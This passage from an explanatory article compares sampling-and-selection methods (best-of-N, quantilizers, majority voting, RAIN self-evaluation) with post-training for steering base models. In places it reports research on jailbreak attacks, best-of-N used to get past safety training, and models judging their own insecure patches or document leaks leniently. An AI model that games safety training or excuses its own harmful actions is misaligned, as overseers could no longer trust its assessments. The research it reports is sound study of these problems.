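Vergara-Browne and colleagues also disagree with Chen, Perin and colleagues about what "superficial" should mean. They see no reason to count only changes to the output layer as superficial, and retraining that layer of Olmo 3 7B gave programs that were neither short nor accurate.

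None of the programs in the study sampled several answers and chose one. A selection program could be very short if its judge were a simple check, but a reward model with billions of weights would add gigabytes. The tasks were maths, translation and following instructions, so the results also don't show how much information it takes to make a base model safe.

### Does training solve problems that sampling can't?

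Performance on reasoning problems is only indirect evidence about conduct, but researchers can check thousands of answers automatically to see how often a base model finds a correct one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same kind of check, rewarding a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, coding and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models could solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could,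 so Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made correct answers more frequent without adding new ones.

A base model given so many attempts might reach a correct answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind its rare successes. Of 25 very hard GSM8K problems that it solved, 24 had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. They also showed that the base model assigned quite high probability to the trained model's answers, though they tested this on only two problems. Training a model on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised the number of problems solved at every number of attempts, so it seems to add new abilities.

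Several groups have since challenged the conclusion about reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a base model that works with images failed on harder mazes even with 512 attempts, while the trained version solved about 10% of mazes with two turns. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found more mixed results. The trained models could still solve 93% to 99% of the problems their base models could solve, plus a few others. On one counting task, training raised success on the first attempt from 4% to 28%, but after 1,024 attempts the base model had solved 40% and the trained model 30%. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that the same training can shrink the range of problems a model can solve at some stages and expand it at others.

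Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the losses in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If a model solves a problem in one of every eight attempts, it is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256. Further training on that problem can't improve the result at 256 attempts, but it makes the model favour the solutions it already prefers, at the expense of others. Most of the usual training goes to problems like this. When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its score at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Even the usual training made some previously unsolved problems solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number.

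*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how bringing out existing skills could look like creating new ones. In a long chain of reasoning, the chance of getting everything right shrinks with every step. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, it will solve it about once in three. The model already knew how to do each step, but someone who could draw only a hundred samples would call the result a new ability. This compounding of errors hardly applies to refusals, which usually depend on one decision near the start of the answer.

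### A few changed words

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested which of a trained model's choices account for its improvement. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with reinforcement learning, and tested both on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American high-school maths competition. On a single attempt, the base model solved 10.0% and the trained model 19.3%.

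They then ran the two models side by side, letting the base model sample as usual except where the two favoured different next tokens. In those places, they used the trained model's token. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's score to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the improvement from training. They also changed what the base model wrote next, and its answers became nearly twice as long.

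Making the base model begin its answers with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its score to 13.2%, accounting for 35% of the improvement. The later tokens mattered more. After the same opening, using the trained model's tokens added 5.2 points. Using the base model's most likely token where the two models disagreed added only 1.5, so the benefit came mainly from the specific tokens the trained model chose. Power sampling from the base model gave no consistent gain on these problems.

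Zhang and colleagues looked at 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times in a row. About 75% of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and under 3% were openings or signs of reflection such as "Wait". The later changes were therefore not mainly stylistic either. Inserting "Wait" by simple rules made the base model worse, so the word helps only in the right place.

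In a separate run they gave each model many more attempts. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base model does about as well with four attempts as the trained model does with one, and about as well with 16 as the trained model does with four. A perfect judge could therefore replace this training if the base model made about four times as many attempts, at least when the numbers are small. By 256 attempts the trained model has lost its lead, as Yue and colleagues would predict.

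The mixture of the two models did best at 256 attempts, which suggests that the trained model's choices are more useful than its own score shows. Zhang and colleagues note that the mixture's lead over the trained model was statistically clear, but its lead over the base model could be chance. They also say the results don't show that training creates reasoning the base model could never produce.

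### What post-training distorts

Post-training can also remove or change behaviour an operator would want to keep. Lin and colleagues found that the post-trained version of Mistral 7B denied that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the base model with the URIAL prompt answered correctly. Llama 2 70B's chat version refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

Larger studies have found that post-training makes models less like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled records of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well models predicted each person's responses. Base models nearly always predicted them better than their post-trained versions did. The average effect was small, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.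 Binz and colleagues don't think post-training has to make models less human-like. A model fine-tuned on some of the experiments became better at predicting people's behaviour in new ones.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well base and post-trained models predicted people's choices in games such as bargaining and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-round games, however, the post-trained models predicted better about four times as often as the base models. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to post-training moving a model towards how people ought to behave, which predicts their choices well until players start to bluff or take revenge. This is a drawback for researchers who want to simulate people, but not necessarily for anyone who wants a well-behaved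 assistant.

A loss of faithfulness to the task is harder to excuse. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (*Emergent Unfaithfulness*, 2026) asked models to summarise pairs of documents that were identical except for one claim, which agreed with the model's beliefs in one version and contradicted them in the other. A faithful summary reports the document's claim even if the claim is wrong. Every model they tested was less faithful when it disagreed with the claim, by 4 to 32 percentage points.

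The biggest change came with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On safety-related topics, a fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 70B summarised 91% of the disputed documents faithfully. After preference training, it summarised only 36% faithfully, and in 47% of cases it reported the opposite of what the document said without telling the reader. The comparison began with fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show how a base model would do.

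Selecting from a base model's answers would avoid these changes to the model, but the selection might still reflect the preferences behind them. Zahraei and colleagues suspect that faithful summaries of false or harmful claims were marked as the worse answers in the preference data. A reward model trained on the same data could also learn to give those summaries low scores.

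## How does choosing among samples change what comes out?

Selection changes how likely a user is to receive each answer. If the judge makes no mistakes, simple arithmetic gives the size of the change.

### Four samples and a perfect judge

Rejection sampling stops as soon as the judge accepts an output, while best-of-N always draws all N candidates before choosing one. With a perfect judge and a limit of N draws, both methods fail only when all N candidates are bad.

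In the RAIN tests of harmlessness, the base model LLaMA 30B gave a good output 82% of the time. If that rate held on every prompt and the samples were independent, four samples would all be bad about 0.1% of the time (0.18⁴). Selecting a good sample whenever there is one would then cut failures from about one in six to about one in 950.

A model could also average 82% by always giving good outputs on 82% of prompts and never on the other 18%. Selection would then remove no failures. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. The middle row of the table is for a model that succeeds 95% of the time on four-fifths of prompts and 30% of the time on the rest, which also averages 82%.

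| How the 82% is spread over prompts | 1 sample | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples | 4 samples, worst possible judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% on every prompt | 18% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 55% |
| 95% on most prompts, 30% on the rest | 18% | 10% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 35% |
| 100% on most prompts, 0% on the rest | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

Each figure is the share of prompts on which the user gets a bad output. The last column replaces the perfect judge with a judge that picks a bad output whenever the samples include one.

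If $p_x$ is the chance of a good output on prompt $x$, the failure rate with $N$ samples and a perfect judge is the average of $(1-p_x)^N$ over all prompts. For a given average $p_x$, this rate is lowest when every prompt has the same $p_x$, so an estimate based on the average alone is the most optimistic one. An operator can check whether $p_x$ varies by drawing only two samples for each prompt in a test set. Both would be bad on about 3% of prompts in the first row and 18% in the last.

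### The best-of-N distribution

Most judges give scores instead of a simple yes or no, so best-of-N also changes which good outputs users get. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability that it returns a particular output $y$:

$$\pi^{(N)}(y \mid x) = F(y \mid x)^N - F^{-}(y \mid x)^N$$

Here $F$ is the chance that a random output scores no higher than $y$, and $F^{-}$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns $y$ when at least one candidate is $y$ and no candidate scores higher. The first term is the chance that no candidate scores higher, and subtracting the second removes the cases where every candidate scores lower. The formula assumes that no two outputs have the same score. If all the good outputs in the worked example count as one outcome, $F$ is 1 and $F^{-}$ is 0.18, so the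 chance of a good result from four samples is again 1 − 0.18⁴.

A language model can write so many different answers that it seldom repeats one. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, use a simpler formula for this case:

$$\pi^{(N)}(y \mid x) \approx N \, Q(y)^{N-1} \, \pi(y \mid x)$$

If we keep the highest-scoring of four samples, an output that scores higher than 90% of the model's outputs becomes 2.9 times as likely as before. One in the middle becomes half as likely, and one that scores higher than only 10% becomes 1/250 as likely.

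Best-of-N therefore suppresses poor outputs much more than it promotes excellent ones. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that it behaves like reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in which the reward is roughly the logarithm of $Q$. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th raises this reward by about as much as moving from the 10th to the top. That suits an operator who mainly wants to avoid bad conduct. Only the ranking of outputs matters, so rescaling the judge's scores makes no difference.

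### How far the outputs move

Researchers use the KL divergence from the original model as a rough guide to how much selection or training has changed its behaviour. For best-of-N it satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(N)} \,\|\, \pi\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^{(N)}}\left[\log \frac{\pi^{(N)}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

with natural logarithms. The right-hand side is 0.64 for four samples and only 5.9 for a thousand. Several earlier papers, including the one by Stiennon and colleagues, treated it as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound, and the gap can be large. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit.

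The same happens in the worked example if the judge only separates good from bad. The divergence is 0.19 with four samples and never exceeds 0.20, because selection has nothing left to change once the bad outputs are gone. If the judge also ranks the good outputs, selection keeps shifting towards the highest-ranked ones as N grows, and the formula is nearly exact as long as repeated outputs are rare. An operator who only wants to block bad conduct can therefore change the model's outputs less by using a judge that only accepts or rejects.

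Another common measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected output beats a single fresh sample. If the judge's ranking is correct and ties are rare, best-of-N wins N/(N+1) of the time (80% for four candidates), because the fresh sample is as likely as any of the N candidates to be the best of the group. Gui and colleagues calculate that no method with the same KL divergence could beat this win rate by even one percentage point. They also warn that KL divergence does not always reflect changes that people notice, such as much longer answers.

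For 64 candidates, the formula gives 98%, far above the 68% in the WebGPT tests. Some of that gap presumably comes from raters disagreeing, and some from the reward model's mistakes.

### The most a hostile judge can do

Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw, however the judge chooses. The operator can only return an output that was drawn, and the chance that N draws include a particular output is at most N times the chance that one draw produces it.

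The same reasoning limits the harm from a judge that is broken or even malicious. If a fraction $b$ of the model's outputs are bad, the worst judge returns a bad one whenever there is one among the candidates, so the risk is

$$1 - (1-b)^N \le Nb$$

In the worked example, the simple bound is four times 18%, or 72%, but the true worst case is 1 − 0.82⁴, about 55%. The bound is almost exact for rare behaviour. If one output in 10,000 is bad, the worst possible judge choosing among four outputs raises the risk to about four in 10,000.

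The last column of the earlier table shows how much the worst case depends on the prompts. If the model always behaves the same way on a given prompt, neither a hostile judge nor a perfect one can change its conduct by choosing among its samples.

The N-fold limit applies to improvements too. Best-of-N can't imitate a well-behaved model whose usual answers are more than N times as likely under that model as under the base model. Sriraman and Block measure this mismatch as the share of the better model's outputs that are at least M times as likely under it as under the base model. The mismatch is extreme on prompts where the base model almost never gives a good answer.

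With large N the limit on harm becomes too loose to be useful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 313 harmful requests. Greedy decoding, with one answer per request, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests, while 10,000 random samples per request gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. An automatic classifier labelled the answers, and with so many samples some of the harmful labels could be errors. But a hostile judge choosing among that many candidates could clearly do a lot of damage, and Beirami and colleagues note that attackers already use best-of-N to get around models' safety training.

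### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor arrived at a similar limit in 2015, while working on AI agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action can cause a disaster if the score leaves out something people care about. For example, an agent told only to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. A quantilizer instead ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by score, such as those a person would likely take, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$.

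Picking at random from the top tenth can't make any action more than ten times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. For the top fraction $q$, the limit is $1/q$ times. Taylor proved that quantilizing is the best of the strategies that satisfy such a limit.

Best-of-N has the same limit as a quantilizer with $q = 1/N$, but it favours high scores gradually instead of using a cutoff. In the worked example, a perfect judge's top quarter contains only good outputs, so a quantilizer with $q = 1/4$ never fails, while best-of-4 fails 0.1% of the time. A hostile judge would put all the bad outputs in the top quarter, so the quantilizer would fail 72% of the time, the most the limit allows, while best-of-4 would fail 55% of the time.

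*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, suggests using a language model as the trusted distribution, with a prompt that asks for a good person's plans. It gives two reasons to doubt the benefits. Choosing the best of 1,024 outputs narrows the range of outputs only as much as halving it ten times, but takes 1,024 times as much computation as producing one output. Stronger selection also favours more unusual outputs, which weakens the quantilizer's guarantee. One reader replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than agents that maximise a score, not safer than the language model itself, and that the bigger danger is an unsafe training distribution.

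That danger is real for base models. Llama 3 8B's base version gave harmful answers to about half of the harmful requests in the tests described earlier. Four times one-half is more than 1, so a fourfold limit doesn't constrain the probability of a harmful answer. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The limit applies to each choice separately, so an operator who picks from four candidates at each of ten steps could make a particular sequence up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely.

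### Aiming at a fixed target

Best-of-N has no fixed target, since each increase in N pushes the result further towards whatever the judge scores highest. An operator could instead decide in advance how much the score should count, and use extra samples only to get closer to that target. The usual choice is the reward-tilted distribution:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

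The judge's score is $r$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A smaller $\beta$ gives the score more influence. This distribution maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback aims to maximize the same quantity, so selection and training can have the same target.

If the judge in the worked example scores good outputs 1 and bad ones 0, bad outputs fall from 18% to 7.5% with $\beta = 1$ and to 0.15% with $\beta = 0.2$.

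*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains how rejection sampling can match this target exactly. The operator accepts each candidate with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. In the worked example with $\beta = 0.2$, the operator accepts every good output and about one in 150 bad outputs. If the model rarely comes near the highest score, the operator rejects almost everything and must draw an enormous number of candidates for each one accepted.

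With soft best-of-n, the operator sets the number of samples in advance. It draws n candidates and then picks one at random, with chances proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero this becomes ordinary best-of-N, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches a random pick. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that for a fixed $\beta$ the result approaches the tilted distribution, with a KL divergence between them that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For scores between 0 and 1, the guarantee is

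$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi_{n,\beta}\big) \le \frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{n,\beta}$ is what soft best-of-n produces. To guarantee a divergence below 0.1 takes three samples when $\beta = 1$ but 367 when $\beta = 0.2$. These figures cover the worst case. Good outputs are so common in the worked example that three samples would be enough for either value.

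Ordinary best-of-N comes close to the tilted distribution only under special conditions. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that in a simplified model of text, the difference per token shrinks to zero as outputs get longer, but only if N grows exponentially with their length. For single-token outputs, best-of-N matches the tilted distribution exactly only if the scores follow one particular continuous distribution, which a finite vocabulary can't produce.

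### Can sampling replace preference training?

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, built a method called QAlign that approaches the tilted distribution by revising an answer many times. It starts with one answer from the model, chooses a random position in it, and has the model rewrite everything from there on. If the old answer is $y$ and the new one is $y'$, it keeps the new one with probability

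$$\min\left\{1,\; e^{(r(x,y') - r(x,y))/\beta}\,\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\}$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. The method keeps a better-scoring answer of the same length every time and a worse one only sometimes. After many rounds, QAlign takes a majority vote over the answers it has collected or, for open-ended tasks, returns the one most similar to the rest. It needs only the ability to continue a given text, not the model's weights or probabilities. Each round depends on the last, however, so one chain of revisions can't run in parallel as best-of-N can.

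Faria and Smith compared QAlign with direct preference optimisation. Both started from the same fine-tuned Tülu 3 model with 8 billion weights, and QAlign's reward model was trained on the same preference data that direct preference optimisation used. Every method generated 1,024 answers per question, so that the preference-trained model could also benefit from extra computation. The table gives scores in per cent.

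| Test | Best-of-N | Majority vote | QAlign | Preference-trained model with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 31.6 | 49.4 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 74.3 | 86.3 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 45.3 | 43.7 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 59.3 | 72.6 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
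| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

QAlign's higher average comes entirely from MATH500 and TruthfulQA. The preference-trained model was slightly ahead on the other three tests, so the result is better described as a draw with one notable win for QAlign, on TruthfulQA. That is the only one of the five tests that directly measures conduct rather than ability. Best-of-N did much worse because, with 1,024 candidates to choose from, it picked answers that the reward model overrated.

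The starting model had already been trained on examples of good answers, so sampling replaced only the preference stage of post-training in this experiment. Nobody tested whether it could replace post-training entirely.

### Paying once or paying every time

The table leaves out the computation used for preference training, about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations. Developers do that training once, whereas an operator has to run selection on every query. Generating N candidates takes about N times as much computation as generating one, and the judge has to read them all. Generating them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

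*HyperAlign* (2026) compares methods by total processor time, which is the training time plus the time per prompt multiplied by the number of prompts. It studies image generation, and the training-free methods it tests guide each image as it forms instead of selecting finished ones, but the same calculation applies to text. Training took 8 hours, and generating images for 1,000 prompts brought the total to 8.83 hours. Two training-free methods took 66 and 83 hours. From these figures, training takes less total time than the faster of the two after about 120 prompts.

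Some papers on inference-time methods compare the computation for a single query with the computation for all of training. *Textual Self-attention Network* (2025) describes a method where a model writes several answers and combines them into a better one. One query takes 11.78 × 10¹⁵ operations, which the paper gives as 0.016% of the computation for preference training of a 70-billion-weight model. At that rate, about 6,200 queries take as much computation as the training, and a popular service might get that many in a few minutes.

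Best-of-4 uses much less compute per query. A common rule of thumb is that generating a token takes two operations per weight, so a 500-token answer from a 70-billion-weight model takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations. Three extra answers per query would add up to the same training compute after about 350,000 queries, not counting the judge. Selection makes sense for trying out a new policy or for a tool with few users. A company with millions of users would normally save money by training instead, unless it reserves selection for risky requests.

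Training can also copy the results of selection. Sessa and colleagues train a model to produce the best-of-N distribution with a single sample. Picking the better of two answers, then the better of two such winners, is the same as picking the best of four, so they can repeat a small step that takes little compute. Gui and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the winning answers alone barely helped, and got much better results by also using the worst answers.

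### Drawing fewer samples

Rejection sampling needs fewer draws than best-of-N when the judge can determine whether a single output is good enough. In the worked example, it needs 1.2 draws on average to match the failure rate of best-of-4. A judge that only ranks outputs gives no signal to stop, because the next candidate might always be better.

*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (Singh and Chowdhury, 2026) describes a method that stops sampling when the model's answers agree strongly enough. The method groups samples by final answer and keeps a running bet on each group, which gains value when a new sample agrees and loses value when it doesn't. Once a bet is large enough, the method certifies that the model gives that answer more than half the time. The operator sets the acceptable chance of a false certificate in advance. A bad reward model can slow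 the method down, but it can't make false certificates more likely. On MATH500, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and at most 512 samples, the method was 8.2 percentage points more accurate than best-of-N and used 61.7% less of the sampling budget.

The certificate only shows which answer the model usually gives, so a model that is confidently wrong gets a certificate quickly. A version that sorted answers into refusals and compliance would have the same weakness. It would certify compliance with a dangerous request if the base model usually complies.

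Madhow and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by adjusting the threshold for accepting a candidate. Their method compares each candidate with a learned estimate of what score is realistic given the output so far, rather than with the highest possible score, so it rejects fewer acceptable candidates. In a toy problem with points on a plane, it matched best-of-N with a seventh of the queries. With LLaDA, a language model that fills in a whole text gradually instead of writing from left to right, it used 20% to 40% fewer queries on a fixed prompt.

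For plain best-of-N, the operator still has to choose N. The winning candidate's score can only go up, on average, as N increases, so the operator can't tell from the scores alone when to stop. In tests on GSM8K with three models, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) found that the judge's scores didn't indicate which N gave the most correct answers. It proposes a statistical method for estimating, from a pool of samples, how well different values of N would perform, so an operator can choose N before using it on every query.

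## Can a model select well without an outside judge?

Training a reward model can take thousands of human comparisons, so researchers have tried to select answers using only the language model itself. An operator can ask the model to assess its own answers (self-evaluation), return the answer it gives most often (majority voting), or favour answers to which it assigns a high probability (power sampling). Only self-evaluation lets the operator specify what counts as good. The other two methods work only if the model's usual behaviour is already good.

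### Asking the model about its own answers

Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, built self-evaluation into the writing process. The models they tested are now several generations old, but many of them were base models. RAIN writes an answer one short stretch at a time, and chooses each stretch by searching a tree of possible continuations:

1. The model samples several continuations of the text so far. Each becomes a branch of the tree.
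2. The method follows a promising branch and asks the model whether the assistant's response is harmful or harmless. It asks with the options labelled A and B and again with the labels swapped, in case the model simply prefers one letter. "Harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" scores −1, and the method averages the two.
3. It updates the value of every stretch on that branch. If "To rob a bank" scores −1, for example, the value of "To rob" falls too. It also adjusts neighbouring stretches with a similar meaning, using a small separate model to measure similarity.
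4. It samples new continuations at the end of the branch, rewinds to the starting point and searches again. The search favours branches with high values, but also tries likely ones that it has seldom visited.
5. When the leading stretch scores well enough or the search reaches its limit, the method keeps the stretch it has visited most. It then starts again from there, and can no longer change that stretch.

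Li and colleagues tested this on sensitive questions from a public Anthropic dataset. For comparison, they generated 500 complete answers to each question and had the same model pick the best one. The table shows the share of harmless answers and, in the last column, how often the model correctly judged whether an answer was harmful.

| Model | One sample | Model's pick from 500 | RAIN | Accuracy of self-evaluation |
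|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 52% |
| Llama 2 7B | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 52% |
| LLaMA 30B | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% | 81% |

The 7B models judged harm only slightly better than chance, and letting them choose from 500 answers had almost no effect. Accuracy rose with size, to 84% for LLaMA 65B and 98% for Llama 2 70B. GPT-neo, an older model with at most 2.7 billion weights, gained nothing from RAIN. Small models, unlike large ones, also became slightly less helpful.

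When LLaMA 30B picks from 500 samples, its picks are harmless less often than its 81% accuracy would suggest. If it were right about 81% of good answers and 81% of bad ones on every question, about 95% of the answers it called harmless would be harmless, but the actual figure was only 88%. Its mistakes probably cluster on certain questions, or it is worse at recognising bad answers than good ones. In either case, drawing more samples doesn't help much.

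RAIN did better and took about four times as long as ordinary generation, while the 500 samples took 500 times as long. Li and colleagues suggest that random sampling searches the enormous number of possible answers poorly, while RAIN can abandon a bad opening early. Averaging many judgements over related texts may also cancel some of the model's errors. But because the search changes which tokens come next, RAIN's 97% doesn't show that plain samples would have included a harmless answer to 97% of the questions.

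GPT-4 graded the answers, so the reported gain depends on an outside judge even though the method doesn't. To check GPT-4's grading, Li and colleagues had ten people rate answers from a different model, Llama 2 13B. They rated 89.5% of ordinary answers and 96.6% of RAIN's as harmless, while GPT-4's figures were 91.1% and 98.3%. GPT-4 was slightly more lenient, but the improvement was almost the same.

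Li and colleagues tested truthfulness on the chat version of Llama 2 13B, which had already been through post-training. RAIN raised the model's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 69.2% to 74.1%, and almost all of its answers remained informative. They also tested RAIN against an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The attack worked on Vicuna 33B, a chatbot built on LLaMA, 94% of the time without RAIN and 19% with it, but on the 7B version RAIN only lowered the attack's success rate from 86% to 72%. The attack was not designed to get past RAIN, and Li and colleagues don't claim that RAIN would stop an attack that was designed to do so.

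### Models go easy on their own work

Later models are much better judges than LLaMA 7B, but they can be biased towards what they have just written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by asking each to rate the same action in two settings. In one, the user supplied the action in a fresh conversation. In the other, the action appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked the model to rate it.

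Every model showed the bias in at least some tests. In one, the researchers hid instructions to write insecure code in the comments of software files, and kept the patches in which the model had followed them. A model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. More reasoning before the rating did not reliably reduce the bias.

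The bias seems to be stronger for bad work. This matters for selection because if the bias raised every score equally, the same candidate would still win. A working software repair outscored a broken one 99% of the time when models rated repairs in a fresh conversation, but 89% of the time when they rated a repair in the same turn in which they had written it.

An operator can avoid much of the problem by pasting each candidate into a new conversation, as the user's text. Telling the model that it wrote the text made little difference, so the text's position in the conversation seems to matter more than the label. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just produced, and weak or absent for actions that another model or a person had written. A developer who tests a self-judging model on a fixed set of examples could therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own actions. Khullar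 and colleagues studied assistants, so their results don't show whether base models have the same bias.

Models are also poor at predicting their own conduct, which limits the value of asking a model where it is likely to misbehave and drawing extra samples there. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict, for example, how often they would give up a correct answer in a particular subject when a user objected. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (a score of 0.35 against 0.24). Asking about the model by name, instead of about AI agents in general, mainly made the answers more flattering.

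### Counting votes

In majority voting, also called self-consistency, the operator samples several answers and returns the most common one, without assessing any of them individually. This makes the model's usual answer more frequent, whether it is right or wrong.

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in 70% of samples and complies in the rest. A majority vote over 15 samples selects refusal 95% of the time. If the model refuses another request in only 30% of samples, the vote selects refusal 5% of the time. A perfect judge would find a refusal to the second request among 15 samples 99.5% of the time. Voting therefore makes behaviour worse on the requests where selection could help most.

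Averages can hide this. The model from the previous section behaved well 95% of the time on four-fifths of prompts and 30% of the time on the rest. A vote among 15 samples lowers its average from 82% to 81%, because voting removes nearly all the failures on the easy prompts but adds slightly more failures than that on the hard ones.

More votes can't get past this limit. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that

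$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \Pr[\text{majority wrong}] = \Pr\left[p(S) < \tfrac{1}{2}\right]$$

where $S$ is everything the voters have in common and $p(S)$ is each voter's chance of being right in those circumstances. All samples for a prompt share the same model and the same prompt. For a choice between two options, the limit is therefore the share of prompts on which the model is usually wrong, or 20% in this example.

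Voting works better in maths because a problem has many possible wrong answers. A correct answer that turns up in 30% of samples will usually win if the wrong answers are all different. On the AIME problems that Zhang and colleagues used, a vote among 16 samples raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 10% to about 17%, although at least one sample was right on 30% of problems. The vote's accuracy was close to that of the model's trained version with a single sample, but voting took 16 times as much computation.

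Errors of conduct and belief vary less from sample to sample. If many people online repeat the same myth, a model trained on their text can produce it repeatedly, and the myth wins the vote. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) shows something similar in groups of AI agents that can see one another's answers. On TruthfulQA, groups that started mostly wrong settled on the misconception, and they outvoted a correct minority at least 71% of the time. Going from 6 agents to 24 made no difference, and groups of different models did worse than their best member. Because those agents influenced one another, the figures don't apply directly to ordinary voting among independent samples.

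A second check might recover a correct answer that only a minority of outputs gave, but the check may need outside help. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), additional reasoning overturned at most 4.5% of the re-examined votes, while a more accurate helper model, which is effectively an outside judge, overturned up to 41.1%.

### Votes on open-ended answers

Unlike numerical answers, replies to a person in distress are almost never identical, so someone has to decide which ones count as the same vote, and that decision can change the outcome. Suppose that, of ten replies to a dangerous request, four comply, three refuse and explain the risk, and three refuse and suggest something safer. Compliance wins with four votes if the two kinds of refusal count as separate groups, but loses six to four if they count as one.

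Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, list several ways to find agreement among such outputs. One asks a language model which response is most consistent with the others. Another compares complete responses for similarity and picks one from the dominant cluster. For programs, an operator can run the code and compare what it does. The first method still depends on how well the language model judges. The second can group a good answer with a bad one, since a careful reply about medicines and a dangerous one may differ only in the dose.

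Voting is therefore best suited to narrow decisions that the operator already knows the model usually gets right. For instance, an operator could ask a model several times whether to refuse a request, follow the majority answer, and then generate the reply separately.

### Preferring probable answers

Power sampling draws complete answers from a sharpened version of the model's distribution:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

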